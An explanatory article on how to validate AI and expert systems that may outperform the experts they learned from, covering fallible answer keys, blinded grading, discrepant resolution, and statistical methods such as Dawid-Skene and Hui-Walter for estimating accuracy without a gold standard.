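# Validating the outputs of learning systems that may exceed their human sources

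## How a system can know more than the experts it learned from

Many computer systems learn from people. Radiologists mark tumours on scans, chess players leave records of their games, and a learning program adjusts itself until its answers resemble theirs. A system's source experts are the people whose labels, rules, records or texts it is built from. Validation means checking whether the system's answers are right, usually by comparing them with experts' answers. This method assumes that the experts know better than the system. That assumption failed long ago in chess, and it could fail unnoticed in medical diagnosis or forecasting.

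In an early case from 1980, Ryszard Michalski, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, and R. L. Chilausky compared two ways of building a program that diagnoses soybean diseases. One was to ask plant pathologists how they reach a diagnosis and write their answers down as rules. The other was to give a program a few hundred diagnosed cases and let it work out its own rules. Their motive was practical. In *Knowledge acquisition by encoding expert rules versus computer induction from examples*, a reprinted companion paper, Michalski and Chilausky (1999) complain that getting rules from experts takes a great deal of time and effort. *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn and Edwards, 1992), a bundle of letters about the data, describes the design: 15 diseases, 35 attributes for each plant (such as the month, the rainfall and the colour of any cankers), 290 cases for learning and 340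 others for testing.

*A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, by Michalski, Davis and colleagues, explains how the program applied the rules. Each rule scores how well a plant matches a disease, from 0 to 1. In the pathologists' rule for powdery mildew, the essential signs (a date in August or September, abnormal leaves, mildew on the upper leaf surface) make up 80% of the score, and the supporting signs (dry weather, normal or higher temperatures) make up the other 20%. A plant with every essential sign and one of the two supporting signs scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The program names the disease with the highest score and lists as alternatives any others within 0.2 of it. On 340 cases, its first choice was correct 71.8% of the time with the pathologists' rules and 97.6% of the time with the learned rules. Most of that gap comes from how the diseases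 were ranked, since with the alternatives counted as well, the pathologists' rules found the right disease in 96.9% of cases and the learned rules in all of them.

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine learning, gave different numbers in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1985). He reported 83% for the expert's rules and more than 99% for the learned ones on 376 test cases, apparently from a fuller version of the data with 19 diseases. The expert, a plant pathologist named Barry Jacobsen, reworked his rules and got them to 93%, then gave up and adopted the machine's rules as his own reference material.

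The margin deserves some caution. Marion Edwards, a teaching fellow at the University of Buckingham, tried around 1990 to reproduce the published results for the experts' rules by hand but could not, even for the simple rules. Her copy of the data, from a public archive, recorded 144 plants as having fallen over despite normal stems, and she concluded that someone had probably swapped the codes for yes and no. She suspected that her file differed from the original, so her letters do not refute the study. Still, any error on the experts' side of the comparison would exaggerate the machine's advantage.

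A bigger qualification is that the learned rules beat the pathologists' account of how they diagnose. The program learned from their diagnoses, and Edwards's tables give "expert diagnosis" as the correct answer in the test too. (Michie calls the training diagnoses "confirmed", so laboratory work may have supported some of them.) If the pathologists' diagnoses were the answer key, no program could have outscored the pathologists. On that reading, Michie has a good explanation of the result, which is that experts have know-how they cannot turn into "say-how", and that the more complex the skill, the more of it they cannot put into words. Jacobsen recovered ten points just by trying harder to say what he knew.

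### What it means to exceed the experts

A claim that a system is better than the experts can mean better than the average expert, better than the best one, or better than all of them pooled. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use the best expert as the bar. Write R(f) for the average reward that f earns over the test cases, whether f is a person or a model. A model f̂ "transcends" its experts f₁, …, f_k when

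R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ).

A system that only imitates experts cannot outperform the best of them. A perfect imitator gives each answer as often as the experts do, including the wrong ones, so its average reward equals the experts' average, which cannot exceed that of the best expert. Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* sets a still higher bar, reserving the word "superhuman" for systems far better than the top humans.

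People tend to forget to compare a system with the pooled judgement of its experts, which can be more accurate than any one of them. Suppose three people label scans as "tumour" or "no tumour", each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. A system that is right on 85% of the same scans is more accurate than the average labeller and the best labeller, but less accurate than the majority vote.

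The gain depends on the labellers' errors being independent. If all three always err on the same scans, because they trained at the same hospital or because the tumour is faint, the vote is right 80% of the time, the same as one labeller alone. If they are always right or wrong together on half the scans and err independently on the rest, the vote is right 84.8% of the time. Voting can also reduce accuracy on scans that mislead most people. If each labeller is right only 40% of the time on such scans, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 35.2% of the time.

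### Averaging and pooling

A model that learns from many people's records can take this vote without anyone organising it. Zhang and colleagues showed this with chess by training small language models to predict the next character of written game records. They drew on about a billion games from the website Lichess and kept only those by players below a chosen rating. The models never saw a board or a list of the rules. The vote depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable move. At a temperature of 1, the model plays like a random member of the crowd. Close to 0, it nearly always plays the crowd's favourite move, so it rarely makes a blunder that only a few players would make.

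At sampling temperatures near zero, chess models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, or up to 1300, played at about 1500. The improvement came mostly from a few positions in which a blunder would have been costly. A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not outperform those players. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to stronger players choosing more similar moves, which leaves less independent error to cancel out. They suggest that a 1000-rated player may be like a 1500-rated player with added noise, but that the same isn't true of 1500- and 2000-rated players. They also say that the effect is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's reach.

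Something similar happens in more routine work. *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026) describes models that learned to annotate images from recorded sequences of clicks. In the training records, 9.2% of placements were mistakes, each followed by an "undo", but the trained models misplaced only 1.0% of theirs.

Averaging, the simplest form of pooling, works in some cases and fails in others, and Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined both in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They invented a world of fictional facts, gave simulated experts partial and partly false knowledge of it, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. When the experts' errors were independent, averaging worked well, acting like a vote. 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right yielded a model that was over 80% accurate. But people outside a field often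 share the same misconception, and then the most common answer is wrong. A model can still do well if experts write mostly about what they know, because most sentences about law, for example, will then come from lawyers. With enough such experts, accuracy was nearly perfect even when each knew only 1% of the facts.

In the hardest test by Abreu and colleagues, no single expert knew the answer. One expert knew that A leads to B, another knew that B leads to C, and the model had to work out where A leads in the end. It got 34% of these questions right, against 20% for a crude guessing strategy, and over 60% when it could write out the middle step. This is the closest result here to exceeding all the experts at once, because a vote among them would have failed, although they might have found the answer by talking to each other. The setting is also artificial, and the researchers say it leaves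 out the discovery of new skills.

### Outcomes, unnoticed signals and search

The routes above use only the experts' own testimony. A learner can go further if it also learns from outcomes, meaning later events that show whether an answer was right and that do not depend on the judgement being tested. Michie describes a student project at Illinois on forecasting the Dow Jones share index two weeks ahead. The student, Helmut Braun, found a company in Indianapolis that sold such forecasts, relying on its founder's skill, and had an archive of them. He derived one set of rules from the founder's forecasts and then another from what the index had done. Michie expected the second method to do better in general, though he gives no scores. The first method is limited because it reproduces the founder's consistent errors. If he always forecasts too low in autumn, a program that learns from his forecasts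 will too, and averaging over them will not remove the bias.

A system can also find signals that people do not use, because labels do not restrict it to the features that the labeller looked at. In a mild example from the soybean program, Michalski and colleagues briefly describe purple seed stain as occurring late in the season, with abnormal seed and purple discolouration. The learned rule leaves out the season and adds plant height, severity of damage and seed size. People had still drawn up the list of attributes, however, and Michie thought that only a specialist could say what was worth measuring. A program that works from the raw image of a scan has no such list. Manheim imagines one that diagnoses a cancer no human can see, a hypothetical example that makes a much stronger claim than selecting different symptoms from an existing list.

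Search needs no expert opinion when the rules of the task define success. In some chess endgames that even masters find difficult, there are only a few million legal positions. A computer can start from the finished positions, work backwards through every position that leads to them, and store the true value of each one in a table. Michie described such tables in 1985. When a game has too many positions for this, a program can learn through self-play, using the results of games against itself in place of a teacher. AlphaZero, the best-known example, far surpassed the strongest earlier chess engines, as Zhang and colleagues note. Few questions in medicine or law, however, have rules that define success.

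### When the system and the expert disagree

Manheim points out that grandmasters could have graded a chess program's moves in 1970, and that their grades would have tracked its strength well for decades. By the late 1990s the grades would have begun to mislead, because the moves grandmasters prefer are not always the moves that win. Chess programs could still be evaluated because they can play one another, and the results show which is stronger. Without those games, no one could distinguish a better move that looks wrong to a grandmaster from a worse one. The imagined cancer program presents the same problem. It scores worse than the radiologists on the day of the scan, and its score improves only if someone checks a year later which patients fell ill.

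Disagreement between a system and its evaluators does not by itself show who is wrong, and every method of checking has to deal with this problem. The reference standard is whatever an evaluator takes as the correct answer when scoring a system, such as a panel's verdict or a biopsy. True accuracy is the share of cases in which the system's answer matches the facts, whether or not anyone knows them. Apparent accuracy is the share in which it matches the reference standard. If a system agrees with a panel on 90 scans out of 100, its apparent accuracy is 90%. That score would be the same whether the panel was right every time, making the system's true accuracy 90%, or the system was right every time and the panel made ten mistakes, making it 100%.

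Agreement between a system and its reference standard can be just as misleading as disagreement, because both can make the same mistakes on the same cases. These shared errors, which often occur because one was trained on the other, are scored as correct answers. The 90 scans on which everyone agreed could include several tumours that everyone missed. The gap between apparent and true accuracy depends on the error rates of both the system and the standard, and on how much their errors overlap.

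Even a well-made comparison can make a model look better than people if they are scored against different references. *PAIR* (2026), a study of household robots, had a language model sort 100 requests by the skills they called for, and used the majority vote of three of its researchers as the reference standard. The model's agreement with that vote was 0.881 on F1, a measure on which 1 is a perfect match, while pairs of researchers agreed with each other at 0.827. These scores don't show that the model did better than the researchers, because the majority vote had already removed some individual slips, whereas each researcher was compared with one other fallible person. A fair comparison would score the model and each researcher against the same panel, with that researcher left out of it.

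An answer key can also be too narrow. *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* (2026) examines programs that pick a suitable software tool or skill for a request, where the key lists one right answer though several would do. When the researchers added the equivalent answers to a key for skills, the ranking score of one unchanged model rose from 53.2 to 64.6. The narrow key also accounted for 47% of the gain that one tool-picking model seemed to get from training. That model had plausibly learned which of several good answers the key happened to list, which raised its score without making it better at picking tools. For skills, however, a large part of the gain from training remained after the correction.

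### A reliable system and a right answer

All of these figures measure how often a system is right, but a grower with one sick plant wants to know whether this diagnosis is right. The learned soybean rules put the wrong disease first in about 8 of 340 cases, and the 97.6% figure does not show which 8. The program did give every diagnosis a degree of match, but Michalski and colleagues warn against reading that number as the probability that the diagnosis is correct.

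Burden (2024) argues in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that people evaluate a system to predict how it will do on cases they have not tried. An average score predicts this well when the new cases resemble the old ones and failures are spread evenly, but often these conditions don't hold. Burden asks what to make of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, if some amateur could defeat it. Its average score might still be excellent, but that score would not help anyone predict the result of a game against that amateur. Validating a system therefore requires a sample of cases like those it will meet and some idea of where its failures cluster.

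Validating a single output requires evidence about that output, and this is sometimes easier than validating the whole system. A chess program with a poor record can still find a mate in three, and a chess player can check it on a board in a few minutes.

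## Scoring a system against expert answers

Evaluators usually score a system against an answer key made by experts. How close this apparent accuracy is to the system's true accuracy depends on how the experts made the key and what evidence they had.

The easiest answer key to obtain comes from a single reader. Hospitals already have one for most scans in the radiologist's original report. For a majority vote, several people label each case separately. A common compromise is to have two readers label every case and a third, the adjudicator, decide the cases where they disagree. An expert panel can settle each diagnosis from the whole medical record, including tests the system never saw. For questions with several good answers, such as what to prescribe, evaluators can use blinded grading, in which experts judge answers from people and programs without knowing whose they are.

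### MYCIN and its blinded graders

MYCIN, a program from Stanford University, advised doctors on which antimicrobial drugs to give for serious infections. Its rules came mainly from infectious-disease specialists. An earlier evaluation had been hard to interpret, partly because it was not blinded and partly because the specialists disagreed about the best treatment. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) therefore mixed the program's recommendations with those of human prescribers, without telling the evaluators which were which.

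A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital, including at least one tuberculous, one fungal, one viral and one bacterial. For each case, MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed treatment from the same written summary, which stopped when treatment began. The hospital's actual treatment was the tenth prescription. Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, wrote down what they would have done and then graded the ten prescriptions, presented in random order and a uniform format. They did not know that one prescriber was a computer. A prescription counted as acceptable if the grader thought it equivalent to their own or a reasonable alternative.

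| Prescriber | "Acceptable" ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most graders (of 10) | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
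| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it was only two ratings ahead of the best faculty specialist, and the comparison covered only ten cases. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that all ten prescribers were equally good. The student's low score contributed to that result, so it does not show that MYCIN was better than the best specialists.

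MYCIN's winning score was only 65% because the graders disagreed with one another. For a patient who turned out to have meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN chose penicillin alone, as did four of the graders. The other four wanted to add a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they marked penicillin alone as unacceptable. MYCIN therefore didn't get a majority on that case, even though penicillin would have worked.

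The last column of the table does not depend on the graders' opinions, since it records whether the drugs would have acted on the organism that the laboratory eventually found. However, prescribers can score well on it by overprescribing. The treating doctors never missed an organism, but in eight cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. The graders could penalise overprescribing, but they could not recognise good advice that went beyond their own knowledge, and blinding does not help with that.

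### What errors in the key do to a score

The effect of a fallible key is easiest to calculate for a task with two possible answers, such as "tumour" or "no tumour". Let a be the system's true accuracy and r the accuracy of the key. The system and the key agree when both are right. They also agree when both are wrong, because with only two answers available, two wrong answers must be the same. If their errors are independent, the first happens with probability ar and the second with probability (1 − a)(1 − r), so the apparent accuracy is

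A = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r).

Suppose the key is right 90% of the time, so r = 0.9. A perfect system has a = 1 and scores 90%, because it loses a mark for every mistake in the key. A system that is right 95% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%. A system that copies every mistake in the key scores 100%, although it is right only 90% of the time.

The copying system falls outside the formula because its errors are not independent of the key's. To include it, let q be the share of cases on which the system and the key are both wrong. The share on which both are right is then a + r − 1 + q, and adding the two gives

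A = a + r − 1 + 2q.

For the copying system, a = r = 0.9 and q = 0.1, so A = 1. For the system that is right 95% of the time, q can range from 0 to 0.05, so its score can range from 85% to 95%, depending on how often it errs on the same cases as the experts.

A very high score also limits how much better than the experts a system can be. The share of cases on which the system and the key disagree must be at least as large as the difference between their accuracies. A system that scores 97% against a key that is right 90% of the time must therefore have a true accuracy between 87% and 93%. A system much more accurate than its source experts would score well below 100% against their answers.

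An evaluator who knows the accuracy of the expert answers, r, and has good reason to think the experts' errors and the system's are independent can calculate the system's true accuracy, a, from its score, A: a = (A + r − 1) / (2r − 1). If A = 0.86 and r = 0.9, the true accuracy is 0.95. But evaluators rarely know r, so statisticians have built models that estimate accuracy without a trusted answer key.

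### When the experts and the system look at the same picture

Shared errors are especially likely when the experts see only the system's own input. Apical periodontitis is an inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root, and dentists look on X-rays for the bone damage it causes. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that detect it. In 33 of them, the key was a human reading of the same image that the system received, and in one more the source of the key was unclear. Only six studies had an independent standard suited to detecting the disease, which was tissue samples in one study and cone-beam CT, a three-dimensional form of X-ray, in the other five. The review was not systematic, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field.

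A key of this kind is weak because most of the disease doesn't show on the X-ray. Researchers checked readings of X-rays of human cadavers' jaws against histopathology (examining the tissue under a microscope). The readers' sensitivity, the share of diseased cases they detected, was 0.16 with a single film, 0.27 with a single digital image and 0.89 with cone-beam CT. These numbers come from one series of 67 teeth and may not carry over to living patients. Ordinary X-rays had a higher sensitivity, 0.55, in a clinical series of 1,508 teeth, but that study's standard was cone-beam CT, which itself misses some disease.

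Alkhattab and Bokhary work out what this could mean for a system that reports a sensitivity of 0.90 against its readers. Suppose the readers catch 27% of the disease. The system flags 90% of the lesions they caught, and it flags only 2% of those they missed, the same as its rate of false alarms against their key. Its sensitivity to the disease itself is then

0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73 ≈ 0.26.

They present this as a scenario for a system that imitates its readers, and a real system could do better or worse. It might do better because X-rays hold traces that readers do not report. In one study they cite, a computer analysis of image texture could distinguish healthy bone from bone whose damage readers had seen only on cone-beam CT. An answer key made from X-ray readings would count every such detection as a false alarm.

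One commercial product that detects lesions on dental X-rays has been scored against both kinds of answer key. Its sensitivity was 92.3% against two readers of the same images. Against cone-beam CT, which two specialists read without seeing the product's output, its sensitivity was 47.9%, compared with 65.3% for clinicians. The first test covered only 60 teeth and the two samples differed in other ways, so the change of key may not explain the whole gap between the product's two results. Hiding the product's output from the X-ray readers would not have closed that gap, because both the readers and the product miss lesions that the X-ray doesn't show.

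Hofmeister, Garin and colleagues (2024), in *Validating the accuracy of deep learning for the diagnosis of pneumonia*, similarly scored their model against two different sets of answers. They trained it on about 700,000 chest X-rays with labels from radiologists' routine reports. They measured AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing earns 0.5. The model reached 0.985 on X-rays held back from the same collections and labelled the same way. The researchers then tested it on 430 hospital patients in Switzerland and France whose diagnoses an expert panel had settled afterwards, using scans, laboratory results, clinical findings and the later course of the illness. On these patients, the AUC fell to about 0.74.

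Hofmeister and colleagues conclude that comparisons with radiologists had overstated what such models can do. That is plausible, but the patients were different as well as the answer key. About 60% of the new X-rays came from bedridden patients, who are harder to X-ray well, and every patient was already suspected of having pneumonia.

Comparing readers of the same X-rays is more informative. The model matched the panel's diagnosis in 71.0% of patients in one group and 72.6% in the other. Senior radiologists matched it in 70.9% to 75.5%, and emergency physicians in 63% to 64%. If a radiologist's reading had been the answer key, it would have been correct by definition, and the radiologists' errors on roughly a quarter of these patients would have gone undetected. Radiologists with CT scans scored 79.0% and 89.6%, but the panel had seen those scans too, which probably raised the radiologists'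 scores.

Records of past decisions can also contain shared errors. Drukker, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, give the example of a model that predicts admission to intensive care and is scored against a hospital's own admissions. If the hospital has been slower to admit some groups of patients, the model learns to do the same, and its predictions are marked correct.

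### Re-examining only the disagreements

Checking every case against a better standard takes a lot of work, so evaluators are tempted to re-examine only those where the system and the answer key differ. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* (Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to test a commercial program that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, on CT scans. The researchers ran the program on scans of 3,316 patients and compared its output with the original radiology reports. The two agreed on 3,221 patients, and the researchers took those answers as true. Two readers re-examined the other 95, with a third to break ties. By this standard, the program had missed 23 clots and the reports 60, which gave sensitivities of 96.8% and 91.6%.

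Neither figure accounts for clots that both the program and the radiologist missed. If there were 50 of them among the 2,588 patients whom both cleared, the program's sensitivity would drop to about 90.5% and the radiologists' to about 85.7%. Langius-Wiffen and colleagues point out that such cases would not change which did better, since they count equally against both.

In the comparison, the readers who settled the disagreements could see both the report and the program's output, so the program's marks may have swayed them. The program's lead depends largely on their judgements about clots in the smallest branches of the arteries, which made up 46 of the 60 that the radiologists had missed. Experts often disagree about these branches and, as the researchers note, tend to diagnose clots in them that do not exist.

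Statisticians call it discrepant resolution when an evaluator re-examines only the answers on which a new system disagrees with the key, then corrects the key. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, describe it as the traditional remedy for errors in an accepted test. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* warns about its problems in an appendix. The system's score can rise but never fall, because re-examination can turn disagreements into agreements but not the reverse. For example, a system that answers 1,000 yes/no questions by tossing a coin agrees with the key on about 500. If the evaluator sends the other 500 to a second reader who also tosses a coin, that reader sides with the system on about 250. The system's score rises from 50% to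 75%, even though its answers are random.

Re-examining a random sample of the agreements as well would show roughly how many errors they contain. In the embolism study, a few hundred of the 3,221 agreements would have given a useful estimate, provided the readers could not see the program's answers.

A system's own answers can also be part of the answer key. Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, criticise a study that compared a commercial AI product with 11 veterinary radiologists on X-rays of 40 dogs and 10 cats. For each finding, the study used the median opinion of all the case's readers, including the AI product, as the correct answer. On average, fewer than six radiologists read each case. If four radiologists read a case and split evenly, the product's answer becomes the median and is scored as correct.

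The radiologists' votes also counted toward the answer key, so the arrangement inflated everyone's scores and did not obviously favour the product over any one radiologist. But it makes the accuracy figures hard to take at face value. The mix of cases makes this worse, because 84% of findings were normal by the study's own key, and a program that always answered "normal" would have scored 84%. The product detected only 69% of the abnormal findings.

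### Cases on which the experts split

An average score doesn't show how much the experts agreed on each answer. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats an expert's answer as the toss of a biased coin. If a share p of experts gives the majority answer on a case, another expert with the same training will match it with probability p, so p is also that expert's expected score. Where experts split three to two, p is about 0.6, and a competent doctor has less than a 2 in 100,000 chance of matching the majority answer on 80 or more of 100 such cases. Where nine in ten agree, the chance is 99%. At p = 0.5, an expert does no better than someone guessing.

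By the same reasoning, an adjudicator's decision does not make a doubtful case certain. If two doctors disagree and a third decides, the answer key records one answer, but another doctor in the third's place might have chosen the other. Elangovan and colleagues would treat the adjudicator's decision as one more opinion.

The study tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays labelled by five radiologists, comparing three other radiologists with several general-purpose AI models that have since been superseded. In one task, spotting medical devices such as tubes, the radiologists reached an F1 of 0.98 on the 345 X-rays where all five labellers agreed, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 each reached 0.76. On the 50 X-rays where the labellers split three to two, the radiologists fell to 0.72 and the models stayed at about 0.76. An evaluator who had only the split cases might have concluded that the models were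 better than the radiologists, although the radiologists' plain accuracy was still slightly higher on those cases.

The other prominent example is weaker. For enlarged hearts, Gemini 3 scored within 0.02 of the radiologists over all 500 X-rays, but where the labellers were unanimous, it scored 0.35 and the radiologists scored 0.70. Only about six of those unanimous cases were positive, so a few different answers would have changed the result considerably.

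Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement among the experts. This is a good way to expose a weak system, but it would not help a strong one. Five readers can all agree that a tooth is healthy because the X-ray does not show its disease. A system that found the disease would then lose marks on the cases the evaluator trusts most.

### Where an expert key is good enough

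An expert key works well while the system is clearly worse than the experts. If the key is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent of the system's, a system with a true accuracy of 70% scores 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 68%, which is close enough for most purposes. The key also ranks two systems correctly, although it narrows the gap between them. If r is the key's accuracy, the measured gap is 2r − 1 times the true gap, so a true difference of ten points becomes nine. The ranking can reverse if one system has learned the experts' mistakes and the other hasn't.

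Expert answers are also an adequate key when the claim is only that a system agrees with experts. Alkhattab and Bokhary point out that if a program's makers claim only that it marks dark areas on dental X-rays, a specialist's reading of the same X-rays is enough to test it. That reading is not enough if the makers call the dark areas disease. In one series of 1,611 lesions near the roots of teeth, 5.6% had a cause other than the infection that a root canal treats.

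When a system may be better than its source experts, the answer key must include information that the system did not have. The pneumonia panel had laboratory results and the later course of the illness, and the dental specialists in the better studies had cone-beam CT. This information does not always have to be collected for every patient. Alkhattab and Bokhary suggest verifying a subsample and correcting the estimate statistically. Later events can also supply the answer, as they do in trials with patient outcomes. Two of the 44 dental studies labelled their X-rays by how treatment had turned out after three and nine years. Their answer keys therefore did not depend on anyone's reading of the X-ray, but the question changed from whether a tooth was diseased to whether its treatment would succeed.

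## Estimating accuracy when no answer can be trusted

Raters who are usually right agree with one another more often than raters who are often wrong. Researchers can therefore estimate raters' accuracy from their pattern of agreement, even if nobody ever learns the right answers. A rater can be a doctor, a laboratory test or an AI system. Medical statisticians developed the idea because they often had no trustworthy test to compare a new one with. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) cites a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating diagnostic tests used no well-defined gold standard.

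Suppose three raters answer the same yes/no questions with accuracies a₁, a₂ and a₃, and their errors are independent. The formula for apparent accuracy applies to each pair of them. If A₁₂ is the share of questions on which raters 1 and 2 agree, it rearranges to

2A₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1).

The other two pairs give two more equations, which makes three equations for three unknowns. Multiplying the two that involve rater 1 and dividing by the third gives

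(2a₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1).

Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the questions, raters 1 and 3 on 66%, and raters 2 and 3 on 62%. The right-hand side is then 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so 2a₁ − 1 = 0.8 and rater 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for rater 2 and 70% for rater 3.

The square root could also be −0.8, which would make the three raters right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. They would agree with each other just as often, so the evaluator has to assume that the raters do better than chance.

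### Dawid and Skene's repeated guesses

This calculation allows only two answers and assumes that a rater is equally accurate on "yes" cases and "no" cases. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) drops both restrictions. Its examples include five anaesthetists who rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. Its model gives each rater a table of error rates, which lists the probability of each answer the rater might give for each true answer.

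If evaluators knew the true answers, they could count each rater's errors. If they knew the error rates, they could work out the likely truth. They know neither, so the method starts from a guess and alternates between the two:

1. Guess the true answer to each case, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and estimate each rater's error rates and how common each answer is.
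3. From those rates, calculate the probability of each possible answer in each case. A careful rater's opinion now counts for more than a careless one's.
4. Return to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the guesses, and stop when the numbers no longer change.

Walter and Irwig apply the same model to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers independently judged whether each man had pleural thickening, which is scarring of the membrane around the lungs. The last column of the table is the result of the first pass through step 3.

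| Readers who marked thickening | Men | Probability of thickening after one pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,513 | 0.03% |
| Reader 1 only | 23 | 10% |
| Reader 2 only | 59 | 2% |
| Reader 3 only | 21 | 10% |
| Readers 1 and 2 | 12 | 90% |
| Readers 1 and 3 | 19 | 98% |
| Readers 2 and 3 | 11 | 90% |
| All three | 34 | over 99.9% |

By majority vote, 76 men (4.5%) have thickening. Reader 1 missed 11 of these 76, a false-negative rate of 14.5%, and marked 23 of the other 1,616 men, a false-positive rate of 1.4%. For reader 2 the rates are 25% and 3.7%, and for reader 3 they are 15.8% and 1.3%.

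Step 3 turns these rates into probabilities. Readers 1 and 2 marked 12 men whom reader 3 did not. The probability that a man has thickening and receives these marks is 0.045 × 0.855 × 0.75 × 0.158 ≈ 0.0046. The probability that he is healthy and receives them is 0.955 × 0.014 × 0.037 × 0.987 ≈ 0.0005. The first is about 90% of the total, so each of these men counts as 0.9 of a case in the next round. Reader 1's false-negative rate then rises to 17.4%.

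Once the estimates converge, the three readers' false-negative rates are 23.5%, 35.6% and 25.1%, and 5.4% of the men, about 91, have thickening. The majority vote had made the readers look better because it counts a man as healthy when two of the three miss his disease. The estimates are imprecise, though. Reader 1's rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the 15 or so extra cases are a rough inference.

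Readers 1 and 3 appear more accurate than reader 2, but Walter and Irwig note that the results could also mean that those two readers tend to make the same mistakes. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Three readers produce eight patterns of answers, and since the counts must add up to the number of men, only seven are free to vary. The model also has seven unknowns (two error rates per reader, plus the prevalence of the disease), so it fits perfectly and leaves no spare counts to test its assumptions. A fourth reader would give 15 free counts for nine unknowns, leaving six to test the fit.

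The starting guess can also affect the result. Dawid and Skene's procedure improves the fit step by step from wherever it starts, so it can stop at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. Yuchen Zhang, Xi Chen and colleagues make the first guess with a separate mathematical method instead of a majority vote, then run the same steps.

### Two tests in two populations

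Evaluators often have fewer than three raters. According to the documentation of Stan, a statistical programming language, the raters in Dawid and Skene's model can be diagnostic tests, and a researcher with a new test usually has only one old test to compare it with. Two tests on one group of people produce four combinations of results and so three free counts, too few to estimate five unknowns (two error rates per test and the prevalence).

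Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solved this by adding a second group where the disease has a different prevalence. The second group supplies three more free counts but adds only one more unknown, its own prevalence, provided each test has the same error rates in both groups. That makes six counts and six unknowns.

Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test.

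| Result | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 14 | 887 |
| Mantoux positive, Tine negative | 4 | 31 |
| Mantoux negative, Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both negative | 528 | 367 |

In the school district hardly anyone had tuberculosis, so the 9 positive Tine results among the 537 people with a negative Mantoux (1.7%) were probably false alarms. In the sanatorium most people had the disease, so the 31 negative Tine results among the 918 people with a positive Mantoux (3.4%) were probably misses. Hui and Walter's equations refine these figures by allowing for the Mantoux test's own errors. They give the Tine test a false-positive rate of 1.6% and a false-negative rate of 3.1%, with a prevalence of 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium.

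The method requires the two prevalences to differ, since otherwise the second group repeats the information in the first. It also requires a person's two test results to be independent given that person's true state. Hui and Walter thought this reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. The assumption is less plausible in their own example, because both tests check for a swelling in the skin after 48 hours, and someone whose skin reacts weakly could be negative on both.

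They checked the estimated false-negative rates against 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture. The Mantoux test had missed 3.0% of them and the Tine test 3.3%, compared with estimates of 3.4% and 3.1%. This is encouraging, but the patients came from the same sanatorium study, and because all of them were ill, they could not be used to check the false-positive rates.

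Constant error rates are also a strong assumption. Walter and Irwig give the example of breast screening, where a device's error rates may change with age because breast tissue does. An evaluator who used younger and older women as the two groups would then mistake a change in the device's accuracy for a difference in how common the disease is, or the reverse. As with three X-ray readers, estimating the model uses all the available counts, leaving none to reveal the mistake.

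An AI system can replace either test. The design would work well, for example, with a laboratory test for a disease and a program that looks for the same disease in chest X-rays, both run on patients from two clinics.

### Limits instead of estimates

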